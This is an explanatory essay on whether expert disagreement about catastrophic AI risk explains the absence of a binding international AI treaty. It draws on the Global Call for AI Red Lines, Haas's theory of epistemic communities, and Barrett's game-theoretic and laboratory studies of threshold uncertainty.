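# Has expert disagreement about catastrophic AI risk held back binding international agreements?

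## What does the explanation claim?

No treaty limits the development or use of artificial intelligence (AI) that could cause mass deaths or worse. One explanation is that AI researchers publicly disagree about how likely a catastrophe is and how soon it might come. On this view, governments accepted binding rules on ozone-depleting chemicals, and later on climate change, because researchers had given them a shared account of the danger. Versions of this argument appear in think-tank analysis and in the literature on AI treaties, usually with expert disagreement as one cause among several.

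### The missing agreement

In September 2025, during the UN General Assembly, two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. A red line is a use or behaviour of AI that an international agreement would prohibit outright. The signatories urge governments to agree on such prohibitions, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026.

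More than 200 people and 50 organisations had signed at the launch, and more than 300 people and 90 organisations have now signed. Fifteen signatories hold a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, and eleven are former heads of state or ministers. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern machine learning, signed. So did OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Daron Acemoglu, and a former head of the body that enforces the chemical weapons ban. Two signatories, Jean Jouzel and Riccardo Valentini, are veterans of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science for governments.

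The organisers' examples of possible red lines include uses, such as handing nuclear launch authority to an AI system, and behaviours, such as a system copying or improving itself without human authorisation. The campaign endorses none of these in particular and leaves the definitions to later talks between scientists and diplomats, so signing commits a person to the view that some red lines should exist but to very little about where they should be. The signed text asks for a working agreement by the end of 2026, but for that date the organisers suggest only a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a joint statement in which willing ministers launch them.

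As of early December 2026, governments have reached no such agreement. The clearest recent sign is that UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still urging states on 23 November, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). That target date falls well after the campaign's deadline. The next day, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he told the Security Council that states still had to agree on common baselines for the most advanced systems and on common ways to verify risks, and he repeated his call to open negotiations on a legally binding instrument for lethal autonomous weapons. Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons for much longer than loss of control, but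 he is still asking for talks to begin.

In September 2026, leaders and ministers of 21 countries, with the European Commission, called for mandatory testing of advanced models before release and asked UN members to consider a new body that would set standards and verify compliance. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, lists Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore among the signatories, and the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India among the absentees. None of the requests Stanciuc describes is to open treaty negotiations. The British prime minister said the same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement, so absence from the list does not prove hostility to an agreement.

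The United States and China have held separate talks with each other. In September they agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that both sides agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). His account does not describe a treaty, and more than a week after the meeting neither side had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). As Bessent describes it, the understanding covers military decisions but not a civilian system that helps someone make a pathogen.

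The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of European states, opened a Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention binds the states that join to keep AI systems compatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It does not fill the gap because it is essentially technology-neutral, as the organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* acknowledge, and it sets no limits on dangerous capabilities such as self-replication or help with weapons of mass destruction.

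### Terms

A binding agreement is a treaty or protocol that creates legal obligations for the states that join it. Declarations and pledges don't count, however many governments sign them. This excludes the 21-country statement, the promises AI companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and, based on what Bessent has disclosed, the Shenzhen understanding. The European Union's AI Act is binding and bans some uses of AI, but it doesn't count because it is the internal law of one bloc.

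Catastrophic AI risk means the possibility that AI causes harm on the scale of mass deaths or worse, through misuse or loss of control. Loss of control is a scenario in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible. Definitions of catastrophe vary. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals made since 2023, uses a phrase from the International AI Safety Report, "the marginalization or extinction of humanity". The Global Call covers a much wider range of harms, including mass unemployment and widespread disinformation. An expert can doubt that AI will cause mass unemployment and still think it could help start a pandemic, so counting the experts who accept or reject "AI risk" is of little use unless the count specifies which risk.

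Scientific consensus needs the same care. It means broad agreement among the experts in a field on a stated claim, and the claim has to come with it. At least four are in play:

- Advanced AI could cause a catastrophe.
- The chance of one is above some given figure.
- It could happen within some given number of years.
- Governments should prohibit certain systems.

Experts can agree on the first and disagree on all the others. They can also agree on what to do while disagreeing on why. Acemoglu signed the Global Call, though he forecasts that AI will raise total factor productivity by about 0.5 per cent over ten years. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), a study by the London foreign-affairs institute Chatham House, cites this as one of the most conservative forecasts available of AI's economic effect. And people who agree that governments should act may still disagree widely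 about where to set the limit. Most of the treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed would regulate any model whose training used more than a set amount of computation. The proposed thresholds range from 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), a ten-thousandfold difference.

Agreement on a claim also differs from a collective statement by scientists. *Consensus, or Not?* (2024), a book chapter by the climate scientist Judith Curry, distinguishes a "scientific consensus" from a "consensus of scientists". The first is a relatively stable body of ideas that organises what a field knows. The second is a deliberate expression of collective judgement by an institution or group, often at a government's request. Curry, a critic of the IPCC, uses the distinction to argue that the panel's procedures manufactured its consensus, but one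 can accept the distinction without accepting that verdict. Researchers may agree without anyone organising a statement, and a committee may issue an agreed text while its members still disagree about much of the subject.

By this standard the Global Call is a loose collective statement. Its signatories chose themselves, many are not AI researchers, and nobody knows how many experts saw the text and declined to sign. It is good evidence that eminent people want red lines, but weak evidence of what the field as a whole believes. The organisers blur this distinction by listing, under the label "Scientific Consensus", a 2018 set of guidelines with several hundred expert supporters and a 2024 declaration by leading experts who met in Beijing.

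### The argument in four steps

The explanation can be set out as follows.

1. Governments have accepted binding limits on a common danger when they had a shared picture of the risk, and have needed that picture to do so.
2. Experts supply the picture when they agree.
3. AI experts disagree in public about the likelihood and timing of a catastrophe.
4. Governments therefore lacked something they needed in order to conclude a binding agreement on AI.

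Chatham House supports the explanation most plainly. Its analysts write that international agreements "cannot proceed without shared basic assessments of risk". Others lean the same way without endorsing the whole argument. Scholefield and colleagues list five processes related to a treaty, with building scientific consensus first, followed by standards, audits, verification and incentives. Guterres said in Barbados that countries needed a shared understanding of emerging risks. The organisers of the Global Call suggest that the UN's new scientific panel on AI publish a brief on the scientific consensus on red lines, and that states then build on it.

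Unlike the four steps, Chatham House's version puts most of the blame on the conditions under which governments receive evidence. Trust in scientific institutions has fallen, partisans treat expertise as partisan, and the companies that build AI systems control most of the technical testing. Under those conditions, governments could lack a shared picture of the risk even if every AI researcher agreed. The report therefore supports the claim that treaties need a common assessment of risk much more strongly than the claim that AI has no treaty because scientists disagree. It also lists the problem last of four barriers.

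### What would count for or against it

The claim that binding limits have needed a shared picture of the risk is historical. In its strict form, it would be refuted by one clear case of governments accepting binding limits while experts were still divided on the risk. A looser version, in which agreement among experts makes a treaty more likely, has to be tested by comparing many cases. Negotiations that stalled until there was an agreed assessment, and then progressed, would support either version. Cases where scientists agreed and governments still signed nothing are weaker evidence against the claim, because they show only that consensus is not enough by itself. The organisers of the Global Call cite the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and on landmines, along with the Montreal Protocol on ozone, as proof that states can agree on grave dangers. Most of these are arms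 control treaties, and it is far from obvious that scientists' agreement brought them about.

Negotiating records would support the idea that experts give governments a common view of the risk if they showed officials changing position after reading an assessment, or rival delegations arguing from the same document. Political scientists explain this kind of influence with a theory of "epistemic communities", networks of recognised experts who advise governments. Evidence that governments reached a common view some other way, such as through an accident, intelligence reports or warnings from the industry itself, would count against the idea. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, base their case for urgent international legal efforts on the warnings of technology company leaders.

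Expert disagreement is the easiest part of the explanation to check, because surveys can measure it. Scholefield and colleagues report disagreement over how likely loss of control is and how soon it might happen. The explanation would be stronger if people of comparable expertise gave widely different estimates, and weaker if their estimates were close or the disagreement concerned matters a treaty does not depend on. The organisers of the Global Call say that the same six areas of unacceptable risk came up independently at all their workshops, including loss of control, offensive cyber capabilities and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. People who attend workshops on red lines tend to favour them already. Still, people can agree on a list of dangers while disagreeing about how likely each one is.

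That possibility exposes a weakness in the argument, because "shared picture" has to mean the same thing throughout. If past treaties required only that experts agree a grave harm was possible, then a dispute about the odds of an AI catastrophe doesn't matter, so long as most experts accept that one could happen. If treaties also required agreement on likelihood and timing, the dispute among AI experts matters a great deal. But the historical claim then becomes much harder to defend, since it implies that scientists had settled far more before diplomats signed. Anyone who makes the argument has to pick one meaning and show that both the history and the AI evidence fit it.

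The conclusion that governments lacked what they needed is a causal claim that a binding agreement would have been more likely had the experts agreed. Statements by ministers or negotiators citing the experts' division when they refused a commitment would support it, but not decisively, because a government that dislikes limits for other reasons can always point to scientific doubt. Better evidence would be governments changing their positions as expert opinion changed. Evidence that governments accept the danger and still refuse limits would count against the claim. The September 2026 statement is hard to interpret. Its signatories cited warnings from scientists and executives, but six large AI powers with access to the same warnings did not join. Something other than the state of expert opinion may explain the difference, or those six may have given more weight to the doubters. Joining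 a statement also commits a government to far less than joining a treaty.

The main alternative explanations, all found in Chatham House's analysis, are that the United States and China are rivals, that AI is economically valuable to the states that would have to restrain it, that no disaster has yet been large enough to force action, and that compliance is hard to verify when China will not let outsiders inspect confidential models. Any of these could have kept governments from agreeing to a treaty even if the experts had been united.

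## How are experts thought to bring governments to agreement?

The standard academic version of the claim that experts give governments a common picture of a danger comes from the political scientist Peter Haas, who edited a 1992 special issue of *International Organization* on knowledge and international policy. In the issue's *Introduction*, Haas (1992) objected that theories of international relations usually assumed that states know their interests and how best to pursue them. He argued that on technical problems they often know neither. For example, a government that can't tell whether a chemical is damaging the atmosphere can't tell whether it would gain or lose from a ban. It has to ask experts, and their answer may shape what it wants.

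### Who counts as an epistemic community

The people it asks may form an epistemic community, which Haas defined as "a network of professionals with recognized expertise and competence in a particular domain", with an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy. The members may come from several disciplines. They share four things:

- values, which give them a reason to act on the problem;
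- causal beliefs about what produces the problem, from which they work out what different policies would do;
- standards of proof, meaning agreed criteria for weighing and testing claims in their field;
- a policy aim, or "common policy enterprise", which directs their professional skills at a set of problems, presumably because they think people will be better off as a result.

Members of an interest group share values and an aim, but they need not agree on how the problem works or on what would prove them wrong. Haas expected members of an epistemic community to withdraw from the debate if new findings undermined their causal beliefs, whereas a lobby would carry on. He took his example from M. J. Peterson's study of whaling in the same special issue. Of the three groups Peterson distinguished, only the cetologists, who study whales, counted as an epistemic community. The other two were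 the managers of the whaling industry and the environmentalists who lobbied on the issue.

A campaign may have sincere values and scientists among its supporters and still not be an epistemic community. *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) gives the example of "Free Tibet" activists, who act from moral conviction rather than professional expertise. They may still take advice from human rights lawyers who do form an epistemic community.

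A profession falls short for a different reason. Its members have similar training and often similar causal beliefs, but they don't share values or a policy aim. Economists are a profession, in Haas's example, while Keynesian economists may be an epistemic community. He also thought that a common faith in scientific method was too little to hold a community together, because people who have that faith can still read ambiguous data in different ways. He set out the distinctions in two grids, which amount to this:

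| Group | Shared values | Shared causal beliefs | Knowledge base | Common interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic community | Yes | Yes | Agreed | Yes |
| Interest group or social movement | Yes | No | Disputed or absent | Yes |
| Discipline or profession | No | Yes | Agreed | No |
| Legislators and government agencies | No | No | Disputed or absent | No |

An epistemic community therefore differs from a scientific consensus. It is usually small and can exist inside a field that is otherwise divided, but its members have to agree on values and on what governments should do as well as on the facts. A survey of whether most researchers in a field accept some claim would not show whether the field contains an epistemic community.

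### From uncertainty to a treaty

Haas called the three stages of this process uncertainty, interpretation and institutionalisation. It starts when officials face a problem they don't understand. Their success may depend on what other states do, or their actions may have many consequences that they can only partly estimate. Officials don't always notice how little they understand, and often look for help only after a crisis. Sometimes the experts cause the crisis themselves, when a finding reaches the news and alarms the public. A crisis also makes it harder for leaders to identify their allies or the strategy most likely to keep them in power, and established procedures may stop working.

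Officials then turn to specialists, who can explain what causes the problem, who would win or lose from a given response, and how a policy in one area would affect another. Sometimes this changes what a government thinks its own interests are. Specialists can also propose some policies and rule out others. Ministers still make the choice, but specialists influence it by narrowing the options.

According to Haas, experts gain this influence by supplying information that officials need about how a physical or social process works and what would follow from acting on it. He expressly excluded guesses about the probability of particular events. Citing the philosopher Jon Elster, he noted that decision-makers can usually list the possible outcomes but can't assign probabilities to them, and added that officials who do obtain probabilities may use them to justify waiting. On a strict reading of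 Haas, AI experts could therefore disagree about the odds of a catastrophe and still be influential, provided they agreed on how the harm would come about and what would prevent it.

In the last stage, the experts join ministries, regulatory agencies and the permanent staff of international bodies, and they brief diplomats and draft background reports for negotiations. When this happens in several countries at once, governments start from similar explanations and are more likely to want compatible things. A government convinced by its experts may also press the others. William Drake and Kalypso Nicolaïdis described such a case in the special issue. As Cross summarises it, governments had not discussed services such as banking as a form of trade, and most favoured protection. A network of specialists convinced them that opening these markets would bring general benefits, and services became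 part of the world trade negotiations.

In this theory, the effect of uncertainty depends on who is uncertain. Uncertain officials have a reason to consult experts, but experts who contradict each other have less to offer them. Knowing that the future of AI is highly uncertain is therefore not enough to tell which effect is stronger. Experts are best placed to influence governments when ministers are unsure and their advisers agree.

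Even when experts agree, an international agreement may not follow. Haas mentioned the negotiations over international commodity arrangements, where specialists reached a new consensus that cooperation would bring no joint gains, and the negotiations collapsed. He also acknowledged many cases in which states reacted differently to the same agreed evidence, citing studies of pesticide regulation in the United States, Britain and Canada.

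### How influence spreads and lasts

The special issue closed with an article by Haas and Emanuel Adler, who had studied nuclear arms control. *Epistemic Communities, World Order, and the Creation of a Reflective Research Program* (Adler and Haas, 1992) compared international politics to an evolutionary process in which new policies appear, some spread, and governments select and keep a few. Epistemic communities contribute at each stage. They propose new policies, carry them from country to country, and help prompt governments' choices. They also make states more predictable to each other, because officials who understand their foreign counterparts' reasoning can form common expectations.

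Adler and Haas concluded that this influence lasts mainly through the institutions that experts help to create. An organisation with a mandate, a staff and regular meetings can go on applying the experts' ideas after ministers have stopped listening to the experts. Haas thought such habits of cooperation could even outlast the dominance of the states that first enforced them. But Adler and Haas also wrote that how far new practices shape world politics depends on how far states use their power to support them, so experts can't impose an arrangement on their own.

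### Two revisions

Scholars who took up the theory generally asked whether an epistemic community existed in a given case. Cross argued that this was the wrong question because such communities can be strong or weak, and proposed that more cohesive ones have more influence. Cross measures cohesion by how members are selected and trained, how often and how well they meet, whether they share professional norms, and whether they have a common culture, with no required minimum for any of the four. A community can be cohesive in this sense before its members agree on the substance. If they trust each other and accept the same procedures, they may still reach a common position.

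The main illustration is the European Union's Military Committee, a group of three-star generals and admirals from the member states. Its members told Cross in interviews that they reached consensus easily, and in 2005 they helped write a long-term plan for European defence that governments accepted. This is a fairly easy case, because the officers had similar careers and their governments had already committed to cooperating on defence. The evidence that they agreed easily also comes from the officers themselves. Cross presents the link between a group's cohesion and its influence as a hypothesis for others to test.

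Cross also gives uncertainty a smaller role than Haas did. Cross argues that officials are nearly always uncertain about international problems, so a crisis may lead them to consult experts without making the experts any more persuasive. If that is right, uncertainty can't explain why experts succeed in one case and fail in another, and more of the explanation must lie with the experts themselves. Cross's historical example is cholera. Scientists had disagreed over whether a microbe or foul vapours caused the disease, and after they settled the question in the late 1890s, governments enacted international sanitary guidelines for the first time. The order of events fits the theory well, but Cross does not show that delegates changed their positions because of the science.

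Claire Dunlop, a political scientist at the University of Exeter, was more concerned with how little researchers had tested the theory. *Epistemic Communities* (Dunlop 2011) counted 638 works citing Haas's article, in 54 disciplines. Few checked whether the experts had the four features, and most used "epistemic community" loosely for any group of experts who advise on policy. The idea's popularity is therefore little evidence of how often it is true.

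Dunlop also proposed separating two things officials might learn from experts: what to aim for and how to achieve it. Ministers who don't know what they want may take both from their advisers, while those who have already chosen a goal will need only technical help in reaching it. In the second situation, agreement among the experts could affect what a treaty contains without much affecting whether governments want one.

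### Objections and replies

Governments often choose their own advisers, and they can choose ones who will agree with them. Dunlop found this in several published cases. For instance, European leaders who already wanted a monetary union appointed the Delors Committee to work out how to create one, so it would be wrong to infer that the union happened because the committee's experts agreed. Haas accepted that some leaders listen only to advice that serves their existing goals, and that they may later cite the experts to share the blame. But he replied that leaders who don't know which policy serves their interests can't select experts on that basis, and that experts brought in as cover sometimes steer the policy in a direction the leaders did not intend. The first reply is more convincing before ministries and companies have worked out what they would lose under a rule.

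The choice of cases is a more serious problem. Dunlop calls Haas's own studies, including his influential work on pollution in the Mediterranean, "extreme examples" that show the most that experts can achieve. Researchers who start with successful agreements and look for experts behind them will usually find some, but they would probably find experts in many failed negotiations too. To address this, Haas had recommended comparing countries where a community was active with countries where it was not, looking at policy before and after it became active, and identifying the outcomes it prevented. The special issue did include one study meant to show the limits of the theory, in which John Ikenberry found that British and American economists planning the post-war economy could agree only on matters removed from the main political fights. Yet Cross reported two decades later that most research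 still consisted of single case studies. Scholars have since studied failures as well, as the title of *When Epistemic Communities Fail* (2018) indicates.

Dunlop's own solution was to judge experts' influence by what officials learned from them, rather than by whether countries coordinated, because experts rarely take part in the final decision. This lower standard makes the theory easier to defend but less useful for explaining why a treaty does or does not exist, since officials can learn a great deal from experts without signing one.

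Critics who emphasise power doubt that experts matter on the largest questions. Ronald Krebs, as reported by Cross, accepts that experts may guide governments on the consequences of pollution or the details of using military force, but doubts that leaders rely on them for basic questions of international politics. Cross answers that many experts work inside government and have direct access to decision-makers. That access does not show that experts change anyone's mind. James Sebenius, writing in the original special issue, argued that experts get their way by bargaining and building coalitions, as other political actors do. David Toke thought Haas had credited experts with influence that belonged to interest groups and social movements. In *Epistemic Communities: A Reply to Toke* (2000), Dunlop agreed that the relationship between experts and other groups was a problem for the theory, but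 denied that Haas had treated experts or their knowledge as superior.

Haas wrote that international and national structures limit experts' influence, and he offered his theory partly as a supplement to theories of power. Those theories can explain why strong states get what they want, he argued, but they explain little about the content of what states agree to. However, the two approaches often predict the same treaty. If a rule already suited the powerful states, it is hard to tell what the experts added. Researchers can separate the two explanations by looking at cases where a powerful government changed its view of its own interests after its experts changed their views, or accepted limits that its main industries opposed.

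Political agreement might also produce expert consensus, the reverse of what Haas proposed. Governments that have settled on a policy can fund research that supports it and appoint committees to endorse it, until the experts appear unanimous. Dunlop notes that a group of experts may also revise its position to gain access to decision-makers before it presents a consensus in public. She also cites a survey of nuclear scientists in the United States and the European Union, whose policy preferences varied with their country and their place on the left-right spectrum. Some agreement among experts may therefore reflect politics they already shared.

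Haas conceded that society shapes technical advice, but denied that it shapes all advice in the same way or permanently. He pointed to corporate atmospheric scientists who stood by findings that hurt their employer during the ozone dispute. He also mentioned C. Everett Koop, the US Surgeon General, who personally opposed abortion but resisted pressure to oppose it publicly on medical grounds. These examples show that individuals can resist pressure, but not that whole expert communities usually do. Dates are better evidence, because if publications and testimony show that the experts agreed before governments acted, political agreement is less likely to be the reason they agreed.

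### When the experts are divided

Haas wrote that when the evidence is ambiguous and experts have split into factions, political considerations tend to settle the issue more than technical ones do. Division among experts therefore rules out one way of reaching an agreement, but politics can still produce a treaty if powerful states want one or the public demands it.

The argument about AI starts from a stronger claim, that governments need a shared picture of the risk. Haas partly supports this claim. He wrote that states must reach "some consensus about the nature and scope of the problem" before they can decide whether and how to act together. But this is a consensus among governments, and he called epistemic communities only one possible source of the information behind it. Governments could therefore reach it while scientists still disagreed.

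The theory suggests that governments will use rival groups of experts against each other where such groups exist. Dunlop found this in disputes over growth hormones and over rbST, a biotechnology product that raises milk yields. European and American experts interpreted the same scientific evidence differently, and each side used its own experts to justify a different policy. She also describes a study by Jeremy Youde of South Africa, where a "counter-epistemic community" offered the government a fundamentally different account of AIDS and radically different policies. A group of experts can be useful to a government without winning the scientific argument, as long as it is credible enough to cite.

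Cross similarly expects conflicting evidence to make success harder for each community, but less so for a group whose rivals are less cohesive or less sure of what they want. A small, well-organised group could therefore prevail over a larger body of experts who agree with each other less, so the number of experts on each side would be a poor guide to which side governments will follow.

What the experts disagree about also matters. In *The emergence of cooperation*, Adler (1992) described the American arms control community as several factions that shared common ground against their intellectual and political rivals. The community still influenced policy, so experts evidently do not need to agree completely to do so. Disputes about how a danger arises, or whether a proposed rule would reduce it, do the most damage because they leave officials without a usable explanation or a policy to adopt.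 A dispute about how likely the danger is does less harm when both sides would support the same precaution, but it becomes a serious obstacle when the precaution is so expensive that only those who think the danger is likely would support it.

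## When does scientific uncertainty stop countries from cooperating?

In Haas's theory, uncertainty gives experts influence because governments need someone to explain the problem. In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, the economist Scott Barrett (2013) studied uncertainty that experts can't resolve. They agree that a catastrophe lies beyond some point, but nobody can say where that point is. Barrett used game theory to argue that this uncertainty is usually enough to stop a treaty from working, even if every government accepts the science and wants to avoid the catastrophe.

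He distinguished uncertainty about the point at which catastrophe sets in (threshold uncertainty) from uncertainty about how bad it would be (impact uncertainty). In his model, impact uncertainty doesn't change how countries behave, but threshold uncertainty usually makes cooperation collapse.

### Why a known threshold holds a treaty together

In the simplest version of the model, all countries are alike. Each pays a cost *c* for every unit of effort to reduce the danger, and each loses *X* if their combined effort falls short of the threshold.

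Suppose there are ten countries, *c* is 1, *X* is 30 and everyone knows that the threshold is 150. If each country supplies 15 units, they just reach the threshold. A country that supplied nothing would save 15 but lose 30, because the other nine supply only 135. It therefore keeps supplying its share, even without the threat of a penalty. Economists call this a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no participant can do better by changing only its own behaviour.

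Doing nothing is also an equilibrium, because if the other nine countries supply nothing, the tenth would have to spend 150 to avoid a loss of 30. Countries therefore have to settle on the safe outcome together, and a treaty is well suited to that. Barrett calls this a coordination problem. In a prisoners' dilemma, by contrast, each country does better by free-riding (leaving the effort to others), no matter what the others do.

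A country would also be worse off staying out of the treaty. Barrett illustrates this with an earlier laboratory game in which six players had €40 each and needed to contribute €120 between them to avoid a 90 per cent chance of losing the rest. If one player refused to join an agreement, the other five would do best to contribute only €84 between them. The outsider could then pay the missing €36 or risk the loss, and would expect to end up with €4 either way, compared with the €20 it would have kept as a member.

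### Why a vague threshold breaks it

Now suppose scientists know only that the threshold lies between a low and a high value, with every point in between equally likely. Within that range, one more unit of effort lowers a country's expected loss by *X*/(high − low). If this reduction is less than *c*, the country gains by leaving the effort to others.

If the threshold is equally likely to fall anywhere from 100 to 200 units, each unit past the first 100 cuts the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. A catastrophe would cost each country 30, so that unit is worth 0.3 to the country that pays 1 for it, but 3 to the ten countries together. Jointly, they should buy all 200 units, at 20 each, rather than lose 30 each. But a country that quits while the other nine pay saves 20 and faces only a 20 per cent chance of losing 30, an expected loss of 6. Every country has this incentive to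 quit, so contributions fall to zero and the catastrophe happens.

If research narrows the range to 140–160, a unit is worth 30/20, or 1.5, and the safe outcome is an equilibrium again.

| Threshold | Value of one more unit to the country paying for it | Each country's share of a safe total | Result of quitting while the others pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be 150 | 30 for the unit that completes the total | 15 | Saves 15, loses 30 |
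| Between 100 and 200 | 0.3 | 20 | Saves 20, expects to lose 6 |
| Between 140 and 160 | 1.5 | 16 | Saves 16, expects to lose 24 |

Countries' behaviour changes abruptly when the range is *X*/*c* wide, which is 30 here. Research that narrowed the range from 100 to 40 would not change what any country does, but narrowing it further to 30 would make the safe outcome stable.

The example assumes constant costs, which makes it easy to follow but also makes cooperation easier to achieve. In Barrett's original version, each extra unit of effort costs more than the last, and effort also reduces gradual climate change. With 20 countries and a known threshold of 600, a treaty can prevent the catastrophe if each country stands to lose at least 421. If the threshold could be anywhere from 590 to 610, each must stand to lose at least 8,703 before a treaty can rule the catastrophe out, although doing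 so is worthwhile for the group once that loss reaches 55. The exact widths in the example are therefore a poor guide to any real treaty. Both versions imply that uncertainty about the threshold can reduce what countries actually do even when it gives them reason to do more collectively.

Uncertainty about the impact has no such effect. If *X* is equally likely to be 10 or 50, its average is still 30, so every line of the table stays the same, provided that governments care about average outcomes.

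### The test with poker chips

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this on 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany. The students played in groups of ten, with ten groups in each of four versions of the game. Each student could contribute up to 20 poker chips, ten costing €0.10 each and ten costing €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group's total fell short of the threshold, every member lost about €15. The instructions did not mention climate change.

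After five practice rounds with changing partners, each student proposed a target for the group and pledged a personal contribution, neither of which was binding. The students saw each other's announcements and then chose their actual contributions once, for real money. A computerised spinning wheel afterwards settled anything that was uncertain.

| Version | Threshold | Loss per person | Average group total | Groups that avoided the loss |
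|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty | 150 | €15 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Uncertain impact | 150 | €10 to €20 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Uncertain threshold | 100 to 200 | €15 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both uncertain | 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

In the two versions with an uncertain threshold, only four of the 20 groups contributed enough to have any chance of escaping. Their chances were between 7 and 20 per cent, and none of them escaped when the wheel was spun. Groups facing an uncertain threshold had proposed higher targets than the others, about 166 chips on average, but contributed less than half of that. Most students in these groups gave less than they had pledged, whereas 98 per cent of those who knew the threshold gave at least what they had pledged.

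The students still gave more than the theory predicts, since a purely self-interested player facing the uncertain threshold would have given nothing. Many gave their ten cheap chips and no more. Governments may likewise take only the inexpensive precautions.

In a second study, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested how wide the range of possible thresholds must be before cooperation breaks down. With a loss of €15 and expensive chips at €1 each, the theory predicts that this happens at a width of about 16 chips. When the range was 145 to 155, four of ten groups made themselves completely safe and the other six had at least a 30 per cent chance of being safe. When it was 140 to 160, every group failed. That range supports cooperation in the worked example only because the loss there is twice as large. The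 results for the known threshold and the widest range match the 2012 figures exactly, so they may come from the same groups and shouldn't count as a replication.

### Later experiments

*On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds* (Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, 2014) found a milder result in a longer game. Groups of six contributed over ten rounds. Each player started with €40 and lost 90 per cent of whatever remained if the group fell short of a threshold. Every group reached the threshold when it was known to be €120. When it could be anything from €0 to €240 with equal odds, groups gave €101 on average. They gave €83 when they didn't know the odds either, because another student had secretly set them.

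The drop to €101 is weaker evidence for Barrett than it looks. With such a wide range, the best total for the group was only €100, because complete safety would have cost the players everything they had. The groups came close to that total, while the theory predicts that self-interested players would give at most €40. The further drop to €83 is more worrying for problems whose odds nobody knows, but it was not statistically significant once the researchers allowed for how each group had started. A short review in *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* also reports mixed findings on whether unknown odds are worse than known ones.

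Under uncertainty, groups that gave more in the first round also gave more in later rounds. When the odds were unknown, the targets that groups had announced predicted very little about how much they gave. Dannenberg and colleagues infer that an early contribution is convincing because it costs something.

Hurlstone, White and Newell, in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals, and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, repeated the ten-round game with 240 people at the University of Western Australia. Halfway through, some groups received a warning, standing in for new scientific findings, that narrowed the range of possible thresholds. The average chance of avoiding catastrophe was 90 per cent with a known threshold and 42 per cent with an uncertain one. A warning that narrowed the range to $84–$156 made no real difference. Narrowing it to $108–$132 significantly raised later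 contributions. The chance of success also rose to 61 per cent, although with ten groups per version that increase could be due to luck. Hurlstone and colleagues point out that groups given this narrower range could have made themselves completely safe by contributing $2 per person more than the fair share of the expected threshold, but only two of the ten did.

The clearest disagreement comes from *One bad apple spoils the barrel* (Carlsson, Ek and Lange, 2024), a preregistered experiment in which 580 students in Vienna played a very similar game. When contributions were added together, as in Barrett's model, an uncertain threshold had no significant effect on how much groups gave or on whether they succeeded. The expensive chips cost half as much as Barrett and Dannenberg's, but the lower price can't explain the result, because the theory still predicts free-riding. With the threshold anywhere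 from 100 to 200, a chip was worth about €0.20 to the student who paid €0.50 for it.

Carlsson and colleagues suggest that their result differed because their students mostly kept their pledges and had no practice rounds in which to see others break theirs. If such a small change in procedure can remove the effect, the total collapse in the 2012 experiment is a poor guide to how governments would behave. But diplomats have watched each other break promises for years, so the students who had practised may be the better comparison.

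In theory, uncertainty can also either increase or reduce cooperation. *Threshold uncertainty in discrete public good games* (McBride, 2010) predicts that more uncertainty about the threshold will increase contributions when the prize is valuable enough and reduce them when it isn't. People give when they think their own contribution could be decisive, and an uncertain threshold sometimes makes that more likely. An earlier version of the study (McBride, 2003) found only moderate support for this prediction in the laboratory.

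*Cooperation in the face of thresholds, risk, and uncertainty* (Rocha, Schill and colleagues, 2020) describes a fishing game played by 256 fishers on Colombia's Caribbean coast. In the game, a climate event could slow the fish stock's recovery once it fell below 28 fish. The fishers caught less when this was possible, and cooperation did not break down even when they didn't know the odds of the event. But they always knew where the threshold would be, so the result is compatible with Barrett's model. It suggests that people can cooperate without knowing whether a danger is real, as long as they know how to avoid it.

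The experiments show fairly consistently that groups succeed when their members can talk to each other and know the threshold. The effect of a vague threshold ranges from total failure to no measurable change.

### The veil of uncertainty

Some scholars think uncertainty can help countries cooperate. The political scientist Oran Young argued in 1989 that negotiators who can't foresee how a rule will affect their own country have a reason to choose one that is fair to all. He borrowed the term "veil of uncertainty" from the economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan, who had used it to explain how people with conflicting interests can agree on a constitution.

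Better knowledge can make an agreement harder to reach. Suppose a rule will give one of two states a gain of 10 and the other a loss of 4. If neither knows which it will be, each expects to gain 3 on average, and both sign. Once a study identifies the loser, that state will refuse unless the other compensates it.

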